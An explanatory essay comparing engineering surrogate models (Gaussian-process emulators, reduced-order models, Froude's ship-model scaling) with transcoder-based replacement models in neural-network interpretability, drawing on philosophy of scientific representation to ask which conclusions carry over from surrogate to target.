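# Surrogate models in science and engineering as precedents for reasoning from replacement models to neural networks

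## What a surrogate model is, and what a replacement model replaces

A surrogate model is a model that people study or run in place of a target that is too slow, too expensive or too complicated to work with directly. The target can be a physical object, a computer simulation or a trained neural network. Engineers have long used surrogates to explore designs without simulating each one in full. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through their internal computations, have started to build surrogates called replacement models. Both groups learn something about the surrogate and infer that it is also true of the target.

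### Three kinds of surrogate

Suppose an engineer has a fluid-dynamics code that needs a day to compute the drag on one wing shape, and she has time for only fifty runs. She fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the fifty results. This model, called an emulator, predicts the drag for any other shape, with an uncertainty that grows as the shape gets further from the ones she ran. The fit uses only the code's inputs and outputs, so it contains no information about how the code computes one from the other. SmartEM's *Overview of surrogate modelling approaches* (2025), a survey from an engineering research project, covers Gaussian processes, response surfaces, neural networks and tree-based methods as ways to approximate simulations that take too much computing to run freely.

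A reduced-order model keeps more of the target. Take heat spreading through a metal part. An engineer divides the part into 100,000 small cells, and the vector $T$ of their temperatures follows

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = A\,T + B\,u,$$

where $u$ is the heating she applies at the surface. After one full run she notices that every temperature profile lies close to some combination of ten fixed patterns. She makes those patterns the columns of a matrix $V$ (perpendicular to each other and of unit length), writes $T \approx Vq$, and multiplies the equation by $V^\top$:

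$$\frac{dq}{dt} = (V^\top A V)\,q + (V^\top B)\,u.$$

The surrogate replaces 100,000 equations with ten. It still uses the matrices $A$ and $B$, so it follows the target's physics, restricted to combinations of ten patterns. If heating would produce a pattern that is not a combination of those ten, the surrogate cannot represent it.

The third kind is the local surrogate. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a large ensemble of decision trees, and an analyst wants to know why it turned down one applicant. She makes many copies of the application with slightly different incomes and debts, and scores each one with the bank's model. She then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. LIME, one of the methods in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018), works this way. The formula's coefficients show which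 figures affected this applicant's score, but they may be quite wrong for the next applicant.

### The parts of a transformer

Replacement models stand in for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or special characters) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

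Each token position has its own vector of numbers, the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, the embedding, and every layer of the network adds something to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update for layer $l$ and token position $t$ in two steps:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\!\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

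$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\!\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The upper line is attention, which moves information between positions. Each attention head $h$ computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, and adds a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. The lower line is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. It maps the vector onto a layer of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and maps the result back. Because both steps only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of all the outputs so far. The later constructions rely heavily on this fact.

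A network is hard to understand neuron by neuron because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this in part to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. Researchers want a different set of units, called features, each of which is active on few tokens and ideally stands for something a person can recognise.

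### From transcoder to replacement model

Dunefsky and colleagues get such units by training a second network, a transcoder, to imitate one MLP layer. It receives the same input $x$ and has to predict the same output, but it has far more hidden units than the residual stream has dimensions, and a penalty keeps most of them at zero:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

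$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

Each hidden unit is a feature. A row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input, and a column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector it then contributes to the output. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the researchers computed which tokens would activate it most strongly. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of mostly Polish surnames. The researchers also examined 50 random features from a transcoder for a larger model and 50 from a rival method, without knowing which method each came from, and judged 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable. They based these judgements on the passages where each feature activates most strongly, so the result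 is less informative about weaker activations.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at the AI company Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $y^\ell$ for the original MLP's output there and $a^\ell$ for the feature activations. Then

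$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. There is one encoder per layer, but a separate decoder matrix for every pair of an earlier and a later layer, which is where most of the parameters go. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

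$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\rVert\, a_i^\ell\right).$$

The reconstruction loss covers every layer's MLP output, so the transcoder has to approximate the network's intermediate states as well as its final answer. In the sparsity loss, $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the loss however strong it gets, and the sum is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Each activation is multiplied by the size of the feature's decoder vectors because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking all the activations and enlarging the decoders to compensate, without making anything sparser.

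Transcoders are made to span layers mostly so that the result is easier to read. When a network amplifies the same information in layer after layer, single-layer transcoders need a new feature at each step. On a prompt that paired Zagreb with Croatia and left Copenhagen's country blank, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features with single-layer transcoders. The cross-layer version collapsed that path into features at layer 1.

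The replacement model is the original network with each MLP output $y^\ell$ replaced by the reconstruction $\hat y^\ell$ and attention left unchanged. Running it is a severe test of the transcoder, which was trained on activations from the original network. In the replacement model, layer 10 receives a residual stream already distorted by the errors of layers 1 to 9, so small errors can accumulate.

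Ameisen and colleagues report how closely their transcoders copy two models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

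The replacement model for the 18-layer network, with its largest transcoder, chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers sampled these prompts at random from open pretraining text, then kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to filter out tokens they considered boring. Leaving out the near-certain cases presumably lowers the match rate, since even a crude copy can finish a stock phrase, but leaving out the original's mistakes may well raise it. The 50% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary text, and it doesn't cover passages that the original gets wrong, some of which a researcher would badly want explained. Top-token agreement is also a coarse measure of fidelity (how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the target's), because two models can agree on the top token and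 disagree about all the others.

These numbers vary in later work with open models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders that account for 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs of GPT-2 and of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of enforcing sparsity on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, with about 1.2 million features in all, which left 27 to 32% of the variance unexplained. When each layer was allotted the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5 to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36, so the surrogate captures the middle of the network worst, where features tend to be more abstract. These transcoders differ considerably in size from Anthropic's, so I would not read the percentages as a ranking.

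Match rates vary even more with the choice of prompts. For example, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement model of a network with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, measured on the prompts of the paper's own memory task. Anyone quoting a match rate therefore has to specify the prompts and the transcoder.

### The local replacement model

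A surrogate that picks a different token half the time is an awkward basis for explaining why the original picked the one it did. So Ameisen and colleagues correct it, one prompt at a time. They run the original network on a fixed prompt and record everything. They then take the replacement model and freeze the attention patterns at their recorded values, along with the denominators that the network uses to rescale its vectors. Finally, at every layer and token position, they add back what the transcoder missed:

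$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat y^{\ell}.$$

The result is the local replacement model. On that prompt its activations and its logits equal the original's exactly.

At the lowest MLP layer, both models receive the same input, so the features take the values they had when the researchers computed $e^1$, and $\hat y^1 + e^1 = y^1$. The residual stream going into the next layer is then the same in both models, because attention applies the same frozen weights to the same vectors. The same argument applies at each later layer, up to the logits. It holds however poor the transcoder is. If every decoder weight were zero, $\hat y^\ell$ would be zero, $e^\ell$ would be the whole MLP output, and the match would still be exact, though the features would explain nothing. The models match because the error terms are defined to supply whatever the transcoder misses, so the match is no evidence that the two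 models work in the same way.

Ameisen and colleagues say this explicitly and compare the surrogate to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. The corrections $e^\ell$ are constants, so if the prompt or one activation in the middle of the network changes, the original model recomputes its MLP outputs but the corrections stay the same. The researchers test whether the two models still agree after such a change to measure what they call mechanistic faithfulness, the extent to which the surrogate reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the target. Their results are mixed.

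The local model makes it possible to draw a graph that a person can follow. Because attention and rescaling are frozen and transcoder features replace the MLPs' neurons, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. Dunefsky and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where two features are at the same token position, the contribution is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. If the activation is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 2 to the later one's input. An attribution graph collects these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the candidate output tokens and the corrections $e^\ell$, which appear as error nodes.

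Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues drew a graph for this prompt in which features for Dallas contribute to features for Texas, and these, together with features for capitals, contribute to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about Haiku and test it by suppressing the same features in Haiku itself.

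Error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for drawing these graphs, warn that when much of the flow starts at error nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked Haiku to write malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals in the request, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

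Freezing attention leaves a different gap in the explanation. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. The graph does not show why attention went to that word, which is the interesting part. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

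### Cost and readability

The engineer with the wing needs a surrogate because her target is slow to run, and she would use the target for everything if it were fast. The researcher's language model is already quick to run, but he can't understand how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it. A replacement model is an attempt to narrow that gap.

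Replacement models make no sense as a way to save computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Google's Gemma 2 takes roughly 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor from Nvidia, for the 2-billion-parameter version, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Hanna and colleagues note that a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so their software keeps the decoders on disk and loads them as needed. The resulting replacement model predicts the next token less reliably than the original, which researchers already have.

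People wanted readable stand-ins for complex models before transcoders existed. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* works through an example from car insurance, where machine-learning models can predict claims better than the generalized linear model that actuaries traditionally use, but are harder to explain. The exercise fits a linear model to imitate the machine-learning one and examines whether it can keep the predictive power while remaining explainable. If it can, the insurer can set prices with the linear model and stop using the other, and then nobody needs to know whether the two worked alike. Interpretability researchers can't do the same, because people will go on using the original network, so a conclusion that holds only for the replacement is of little use to them.

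Researchers studying a neural network have an advantage over the engineer. She can check her emulator at a handful of new shapes, and each check takes a day. They can run the original network on any prompt, look at every activation inside it, and change one to see what happens. They can do any one of these checks, though there are too many possible prompts to do them all.

It also raises the standard he can reasonably be held to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) requires a replacement model to explain the behaviour fully without corrections, and to respond to perturbations as the original does. Work in the field often settles for less. *DifFRACT* (2026), for example, swaps all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] for transcoders, with no error terms, and compares pictures for the same prompts. The composition, the placement of objects and the style survive, while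 textures, small objects and sharp edges change. The paper concludes from this that its transcoders are faithful enough for analysing circuits, which means making claims about how the generator works inside. But the comparison shows only that the outputs are similar, which an engineer also asks of an emulator without expecting it to resemble her code.

This raises two questions, for the wing as much as for the language model. For which inputs and which kinds of claim does a conclusion about the surrogate also hold for the target? Where it does hold, has anyone explained the target, or only found a second system that happens to behave like it?

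## Stating which conclusion is to carry over, and by what rule

An engineer who has fitted an emulator to fifty runs of a fluid-dynamics code can plot the emulator and find the wing shape where its drag is lowest. Concluding that this shape also has the lowest drag in the code is a further step that needs justification. *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (Swoyer, 1991) introduced the term "surrogative reasoning" for reasoning directly about a representation in order to draw conclusions about what it represents. Philosophers of science disagree about what justifies the step from one to the other.

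### Resemblance and shared structure

For Swoyer, conclusions carry over because the surrogate and its target share a structure. The main example in Contessa (2007), *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, is a map of the London Underground. Each circle on the map corresponds to one station, and a coloured line joins two circles when a direct train runs between their stations. A one-to-one pairing that preserves relations in this way is an isomorphism. It lets us translate any true statement about which circles are joined into a true statement about which stations have direct trains between them.

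On similarity accounts, a model represents its target if the two have relevant properties in common. Isomorphism accounts are stricter and require the two to have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) collects the standard objections to both views. Similarity is symmetric, so if it were enough for representation, a ship would represent its scale model. Any two things are also alike in some respect. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand looks like Winston Churchill, though the ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn a picture of him. Isomorphism is not enough either, because a pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain electric circuit, and structure alone can't determine which of them a model represents. A mistaken model is not isomorphic to its target, so on a strict reading it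 would not count as a model of that target, even a bad one.

Ronald Giere, who defends similarity, replies that a scientist uses a model by hypothesizing that it is similar to its target in stated respects, to a stated degree, for some purpose. The hypothesis can be false, so the account allows for bad models. The encyclopedia's objection is that the user's intentions now establish the representation, and similarity is reduced to a standard of accuracy. This weakens similarity as a theory of representation, but it matters little to someone judging an inference, who is concerned with accuracy. Giere's version requires her to say which similarities matter, so she cannot appeal to resemblance in general. A replacement model has the same embedding and attention heads as the original network, for example, but this has no bearing on whether a particular feature does the same job in both.

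Another objection to structural accounts is that an isomorphism holds between two structures, and a bridge or a population of rabbits has no definite structure until someone decides what to count as its parts and relations. Bas van Fraassen answers that scientists compare the model with data extracted from the target, and that in use there is no practical difference between representing the data and representing the thing. The objection also applies to neural networks, even though they are mathematical objects. The same activations can be divided into neurons or into features, and the edges of an attribution graph exist only under the second division, which came from training a transcoder.

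### Valid and sound inferences

Suárez (2004), in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, doubts that any single relation justifies the step from model to target in every case. He gives only two necessary conditions. The model must have representational force, meaning that its intended use leads a competent and informed person to think of the target. It must also allow such a person to draw specific inferences about the target. In his example, a sheet of paper stands for the sea and two pens stand for ships. Someone moving the pens can infer that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide. They could not infer this if the paper stood for the ships and the pens for the sea.

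Contessa objects that this leaves the ability to draw inferences unexplained, as mysterious as fortune-telling. Suárez can reply that some stronger condition, such as isomorphism or similarity, will typically hold in each case, but there is no reason to expect the same one everywhere. Chakravartty (2009), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, argues that accounts based on similarity or structure only appear to conflict with accounts based on use and inference. It seems possible to hold both, since a shared structure may be what makes the user's inferences true.

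In Contessa's own account, the user first interprets the model by taking its objects to denote objects in the target and its relations to denote relations in the target. This interpretation gives the user rules of inference. If circle A denotes station A, circle B denotes station B, and a light blue line denotes the Victoria line, then the user may infer from a light blue line between the circles that Victoria line trains run between the stations. An inference is valid if it follows the rules, and sound if its conclusion is also true of the target. A map from the 1930s shows no direct connection between Euston and Oxford Circus. Inferring from it that there is no direct train today is valid but unsound, because the Victoria line now runs between them.

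One objection is that validity is too easy to achieve. If someone lets the electron in Rutherford's model of the atom stand for a hockey puck and the nucleus for the ice, it is valid to infer that the puck is negatively charged. Contessa accepts this, and holds that the atom model then represents the puck, though entirely unfaithfully, just as a serious scientific model can be wrong in every respect and still be a model of its target. Accorinti (2022), in *The Problem of Representation*, argues that sound inference has advantages as a criterion that Contessa has given no good reason to dismiss.

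An inference from a replacement model to the original model can break the rules for what carries over, or it can follow them and still reach a false conclusion. In the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, an edge gives the direct contribution of one feature to another inside the local replacement model. It doesn't show what would happen if the features were missing. A reader who infers from a thick edge that Claude 3.5 Haiku could not have answered "Austin" without the Texas features has therefore made an invalid inference, even if the conclusion happens to be true. The rules do allow a reader to infer that Texas features contributed to the answer in Haiku, but whether that conclusion is true depends on how Haiku actually produced the answer.

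Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) argue in *Scientific Representation* that a model represents its target because it yields justified conclusions about it, not the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require a justified conclusion to answer a relevant question about the target and follow from the model. The user must also have interpreted the model's elements appropriately, the model's values must come from measurements of the target, and nothing known may defeat the inference. The main objection is that interpreting the model's elements already involves representation, which the account is meant to explain. Khalifa and colleagues think they can avoid this problem. Even if they can't, the conditions are a useful checklist for inferences from a surrogate.

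### A ship model and its key

A model often lacks the property that the user wants to attribute to the target. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, put a translation step at the centre of their account, which they call DEKI, after denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. The model denotes the target. It exemplifies certain features, which means that it has them and the context singles them out. A ship model in a towing tank exemplifies its resistance to being pulled, not its colour. A key converts these features into others, and the user imputes one or more of those to the target.

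Their example is William Froude's nineteenth-century method for predicting how much resistance a ship will meet. Take a ship 150 metres long that is to travel at 10 metres per second, and a 1:25 model of it, 6 metres long. Two numbers describe the flow around a hull of length $L$ moving at speed $V$:

$$\mathrm{Fr} = \frac{V}{\sqrt{gL}}, \qquad \mathrm{Re} = \frac{VL}{\nu},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\nu$ is the viscosity of the water divided by its density. The Froude number, Fr, governs the waves that the hull makes, and the Reynolds number, Re, governs the friction of water along its surface.

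Froude found that a ship and its model produce the same wave pattern, at different sizes, when their speeds are in the ratio of the square roots of their lengths, that is, when their Froude numbers are equal. The ship is 25 times as long as the model, so its speed is $\sqrt{25} = 5$ times the model's, and the engineer tows the model at 2 metres per second to represent the ship at 10. The ship's waves are then 25 times as high as the model's. They exert 25 times the pressure on the hull, over $25^2 = 625$ times the area, so the force is $25^3 = 15{,}625$ times as large. This is also the ratio of the two displacements (the amounts of water the floating hulls push aside), and Froude stated his rule in terms of displacement.

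Friction follows a different rule. The ship's Reynolds number is $5 \times 25 = 125$ times the model's. To make the Reynolds numbers equal in the same water, the engineer would have to tow the model at 250 metres per second, and then the waves would be wrong. No single speed gets both right. So Froude dragged planks through a tank at Torquay, varying their length and finish (varnish, paraffin wax, tin foil, bare wood), and derived an empirical formula for friction alone:

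$$R_F = f\,S\,V^{1.825},$$

where $S$ is the wetted area and $f$ depends on the hull's roughness and length.

Suppose the towed model meets a total resistance of 50 newtons, 35 of them from friction according to the formula. The remaining 15 newtons are wave resistance, so the ship's wave resistance is $15 \times 15{,}625$, or about 234,000 newtons. The engineer then calculates the ship's friction from the formula, using the ship's area, speed and coefficient. If $f$ were the same for both hulls, friction would be about 413,000 newtons and total resistance 647,000. Multiplying all 50 newtons by 15,625 would have given 781,000, about a fifth too much. The real error would be larger, because $f$ is smaller for a longer hull.

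The parts of the key rest on different evidence, so each can fail separately. The factor for the wetted area comes from geometry, the rule for wave resistance from observing hulls at corresponding speeds, and the friction formula from planks rather than ships. The key also assumes that total resistance can be separated into wave resistance and friction, which is only approximately true.

One objection to DEKI is that a key is just a similarity hypothesis. Nguyen and Frigg answer that some keys are pure convention. For example, litmus paper turns red in acid, but redness doesn't resemble acidity. A more serious criticism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from Millson and Risjord, is that the account gives no way to distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. Nguyen and Frigg largely concede this. They hold that whether the target has the imputed feature must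 be settled elsewhere, and that the model's users must fill in the key. That seems right, so their account identifies where a rule is needed but doesn't supply one.

The natural key for a replacement model is identity. If suppressing a feature in the surrogate lowers the logit for "Austin" by 2, one imputes a drop of 2 to the original network. But the corrections that make the local replacement model match the network are constants for one unaltered prompt, so there is no reason to expect the same drop in the network when the feature is suppressed. Nguyen and Frigg allow a key to output something vaguer, such as a range for the ship's resistance. A researcher could likewise impute only that the logit will fall, or that it will fall by between 1 and 4. These vaguer claims need less evidence and would be enough for many purposes.

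### Adequacy for a purpose

The ship model predicts wave resistance very well and is useless for predicting the temperature in the engine room, but nobody counts that as a fault. Wendy Parker generalizes this point in *An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), where evaluating a model means asking whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than how accurately it represents its target overall. *Model Evaluation* (Parker 2024) adds that evaluators may have to look beyond the relation between model and target, depending on how they conceive of quality. For example, an emulator may be accurate enough to choose a wing, but if it takes a week to fit, it is no use to a designer who needs an answer the same day.

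Climate scientists have applied something like this standard to the models in CMIP6, an international comparison of climate models. They gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not reduce their weight when estimating certain other variables. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) presents this as a case of judging models by the purpose they are used for.

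On this view, a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons should still pass for some purposes, as the car insurer's linear model would. The reasons start to matter when the purpose is to predict what happens after a change, or to explain, and whether a surrogate can explain its target at all is disputed. Adequacy can also be hard to establish even when the purpose is clear. Nobody can yet compare a model's estimate of warming in 2090 with the actual warming, so the model's adequacy for that purpose is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

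Anyone who calls a replacement model "faithful" therefore needs to say which conclusions about the original it supports. The replacement that agreed with its 18-layer original on half of the test prompts would be a poor substitute for generating text. It may still be adequate for suggesting which features to suppress in the original, because a bad suggestion leads only to a failed experiment. It is much less clear that the replacement is adequate for certifying that the original contains no dangerous mechanism, because such a mechanism could depend on a feature the replacement lacks.

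### The extrapolator's circle

All of these accounts eventually need evidence that the target is like the surrogate in the respect that matters. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks emphasized the difficulty this creates, known as the extrapolator's circle, in *Brute Science* (1996), a critique of animal experimentation. To infer from rats that a chemical will harm people, a toxicologist has to know that the relevant mechanism works the same way in both. But she has to study the mechanism in people to find that out, and then she no longer needs the rats.

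Daniel Steel replies in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) that a researcher can establish the likeness between a model and its target from partial knowledge of the target. In the method he calls comparative process tracing, she works out the mechanism in the animal, then compares the species only at the stages where important differences are likely. If every important difference at an early stage must show up at a later one, comparing the later stage is enough. For example, aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds, readily causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. The two animals process it differently, and people are more like rats at the stages where they differ, so the rat is the better guide to human risk.

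The reply works only if the toxicologist can observe the stage more easily than the outcome. That is plausible for a slow disease, since a chemical trace in the body can appear long before a tumour. But to be confident that all the important differences pass through the stage she checks, she must already know something about the human mechanism, and if she is wrong, the comparison will miss the difference. Steel's reasoning is therefore still circular, though in favourable cases harmlessly so. Naval architects avoid the circularity because they can compare the measured performance of ships already built with the predictions from their models, and apply the same key to the next hull of a similar kind.

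Researchers who study neural networks are much better placed than the toxicologist, because they can observe and alter every stage of the target. For example, they can measure whether a transcoder reproduces the output of layer 12 on a given prompt. Similar access to the toxicologist's target would make the rat redundant, but a surrogate for a neural network remains useful because measuring the original network does not make it easier to interpret.

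Access to the original network has limits, though. To compare a feature in the surrogate with the "same" step in the original, a researcher has to find that step first, usually by looking along the direction that the transcoder supplied. If the transcoder has divided the computation badly, the comparison uses the same bad divisions, and it can't reveal a step for which the transcoder has no feature. Error nodes do at least show how much is missing on a prompt. Researchers can also run only some of the possible prompts. The circularity nearly disappears on the prompts they have run, but on the rest a researcher, like the toxicologist, is arguing from cases she has examined to cases she hasn't, and she needs a reason to think that the mechanism stays the same.

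### Four kinds of claim

How much evidence an inference needs depends on which conclusion is to carry over from the surrogate to the target. The simplest conclusion is about the target's output, such as that this wing has a drag of 400 newtons or that Haiku answers "Austin". One can test it by running the target on the same input and comparing the outputs.

The claim that a surrogate depends on the same inputs as the original model is stronger than the claim that their outputs match. Suppose that in a bank's test set, every well-paid applicant has low debts and every other applicant has high debts. A surrogate that looks only at income could then agree with the bank's model on every applicant, although the bank's model looks only at debt. Comparing outputs on more applicants of the same sort would not expose the difference. The test is to vary income while holding debt fixed and see whether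 the bank's score changes.

Claims about internal steps can be wrong even when the outputs, and their dependence on the inputs, are right everywhere. One program might add two three-digit numbers by carrying digits and another by looking up the answer in a stored table. They give the same sum for every pair, and both depend on the two numbers in the same way. Telling them apart requires looking inside, or damaging a part and seeing what goes wrong. If deleting one table entry spoils a single sum, while breaking the carrying step spoils many, that is evidence about how each program works. The claim that Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas is also a claim about internal steps.

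The remaining claims are about untested inputs, and any of the other three kinds can be extended into one. For outputs, one might claim that the emulator's drag will match the code's on a shape nobody has run. For internal steps, one might claim that Haiku identifies the state as an intermediate step whenever someone asks it for the capital of the state containing a given city. Checks on tested inputs can't settle such claims without some reason to think the new inputs are like the old ones. Interpretability researchers often want conclusions about internal steps that hold well beyond the prompts they traced, so they need both the checks and evidence that the new prompts are similar.

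## Measuring a surrogate's error on cases it has not seen

An engineer builds an emulator to predict a simulator's output for inputs she has not run, so she needs to estimate the error of unchecked predictions. An experimenter would usually repeat a measurement and look at the scatter, but a simulator is normally deterministic. If the engineer runs it twice on the same wing shape, she gets the same drag. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, dealt with this by treating the simulator's output as if a random process had generated it. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, interpret that randomness as the engineer's uncertainty, before she runs the code, about the one number it will return.

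### Choosing the runs

A modeler learns nothing by repeating a run, so she spreads her runs out. Haaland, Wang and Maheshwari (2014) recommend a small fill distance, meaning that no point in the region of interest is far from its nearest run, and a large separation distance, meaning that no two runs are very close together. These aims conflict only weakly, and separation matters because nearly identical runs waste computing time and make the emulator's equations numerically unstable.

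Latin hypercube sampling is a common way to spread runs out. To place 20 runs over two inputs, the engineer divides each input's range into 20 equal intervals and arranges the runs so that every interval of each input contains exactly one. She then tries 20 different values of each input, whereas a five-by-four grid would try only five values of one and four of the other.

### The predictive mean and variance

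A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The engineer specifies it with a mean function $m(x)$, which is her guess before any runs, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. For a single input, the widely used squared-exponential kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

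The variance $\sigma^2$ determines how much outputs typically differ from the mean, and the length $\ell$ determines how quickly the correlation between outputs falls as their inputs move apart. With $\ell = 1$, two outputs have a correlation of 0.61 if their inputs are one unit apart and 0.01 if they are three units apart.

Suppose she has run the code at $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and collected the outputs in a vector $y$. Let $\mathbf{m}$ hold the prior means at those inputs, $K$ the covariances between every pair of runs, and $k_*$ the covariances between a new input $x^*$ and each run. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, give the standard results:

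$$\text{mean}(x^*) = m(x^*) + k_*^\top K^{-1}(y - \mathbf{m}), \qquad \text{var}(x^*) = k(x^*,x^*) - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_*.$$

The mean starts from the prior guess and shifts towards the results of nearby runs. The variance starts at $\sigma^2$ and falls by an amount that depends on how closely the new input is related to the runs. At an input already run, the emulator reproduces the output exactly and the variance is zero.

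The formula for the variance does not include the outputs $y$, so once the engineer has chosen a kernel, she can calculate how uncertain her predictions would be after any set of runs without doing the runs. Sacks and colleagues use the statistical model this way, as a basis for choosing inputs. But a surprising output doesn't widen the error bar unless the engineer then changes the kernel.

### A small example

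Let the target be $x^2$, run at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. Both runs return 1. Take a prior mean of zero, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\ell = 1$. The covariance between the runs is $e^{-2} = 0.135$, so

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.135 \\ 0.135 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1}y = \begin{pmatrix} 0.881 \\ 0.881 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariance between $x = 0$ and each run is $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$. The predicted mean there is $2 \times 0.607 \times 0.881 = 1.07$, and the variance is $1 - 2 \times 0.607^2 \times 0.881 = 0.35$, so the standard deviation is 0.59. The same calculation gives the remaining predictions in the table, at two other inputs. The standardized error is the true value minus the prediction, divided by the standard deviation.

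| Input | Prediction | Standard deviation | True value | Standardized error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.095 | 0.81 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 9 | 9.0 |

At $x = 3$ the runs are too far away to have much influence, so the emulator almost returns to its prior, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Under that prior, an output of 9 is practically impossible at any input. The predicted standard deviation of 0.99 therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed prior variance, $\sigma^2 = 1$. If the engineer had chosen $\sigma^2 = 100$, the prediction would still be 0.12, because $\sigma^2$ cancels out of the mean, but the standard deviation would be 9.9 and the standardized error would be 0.9, which is not unusual.

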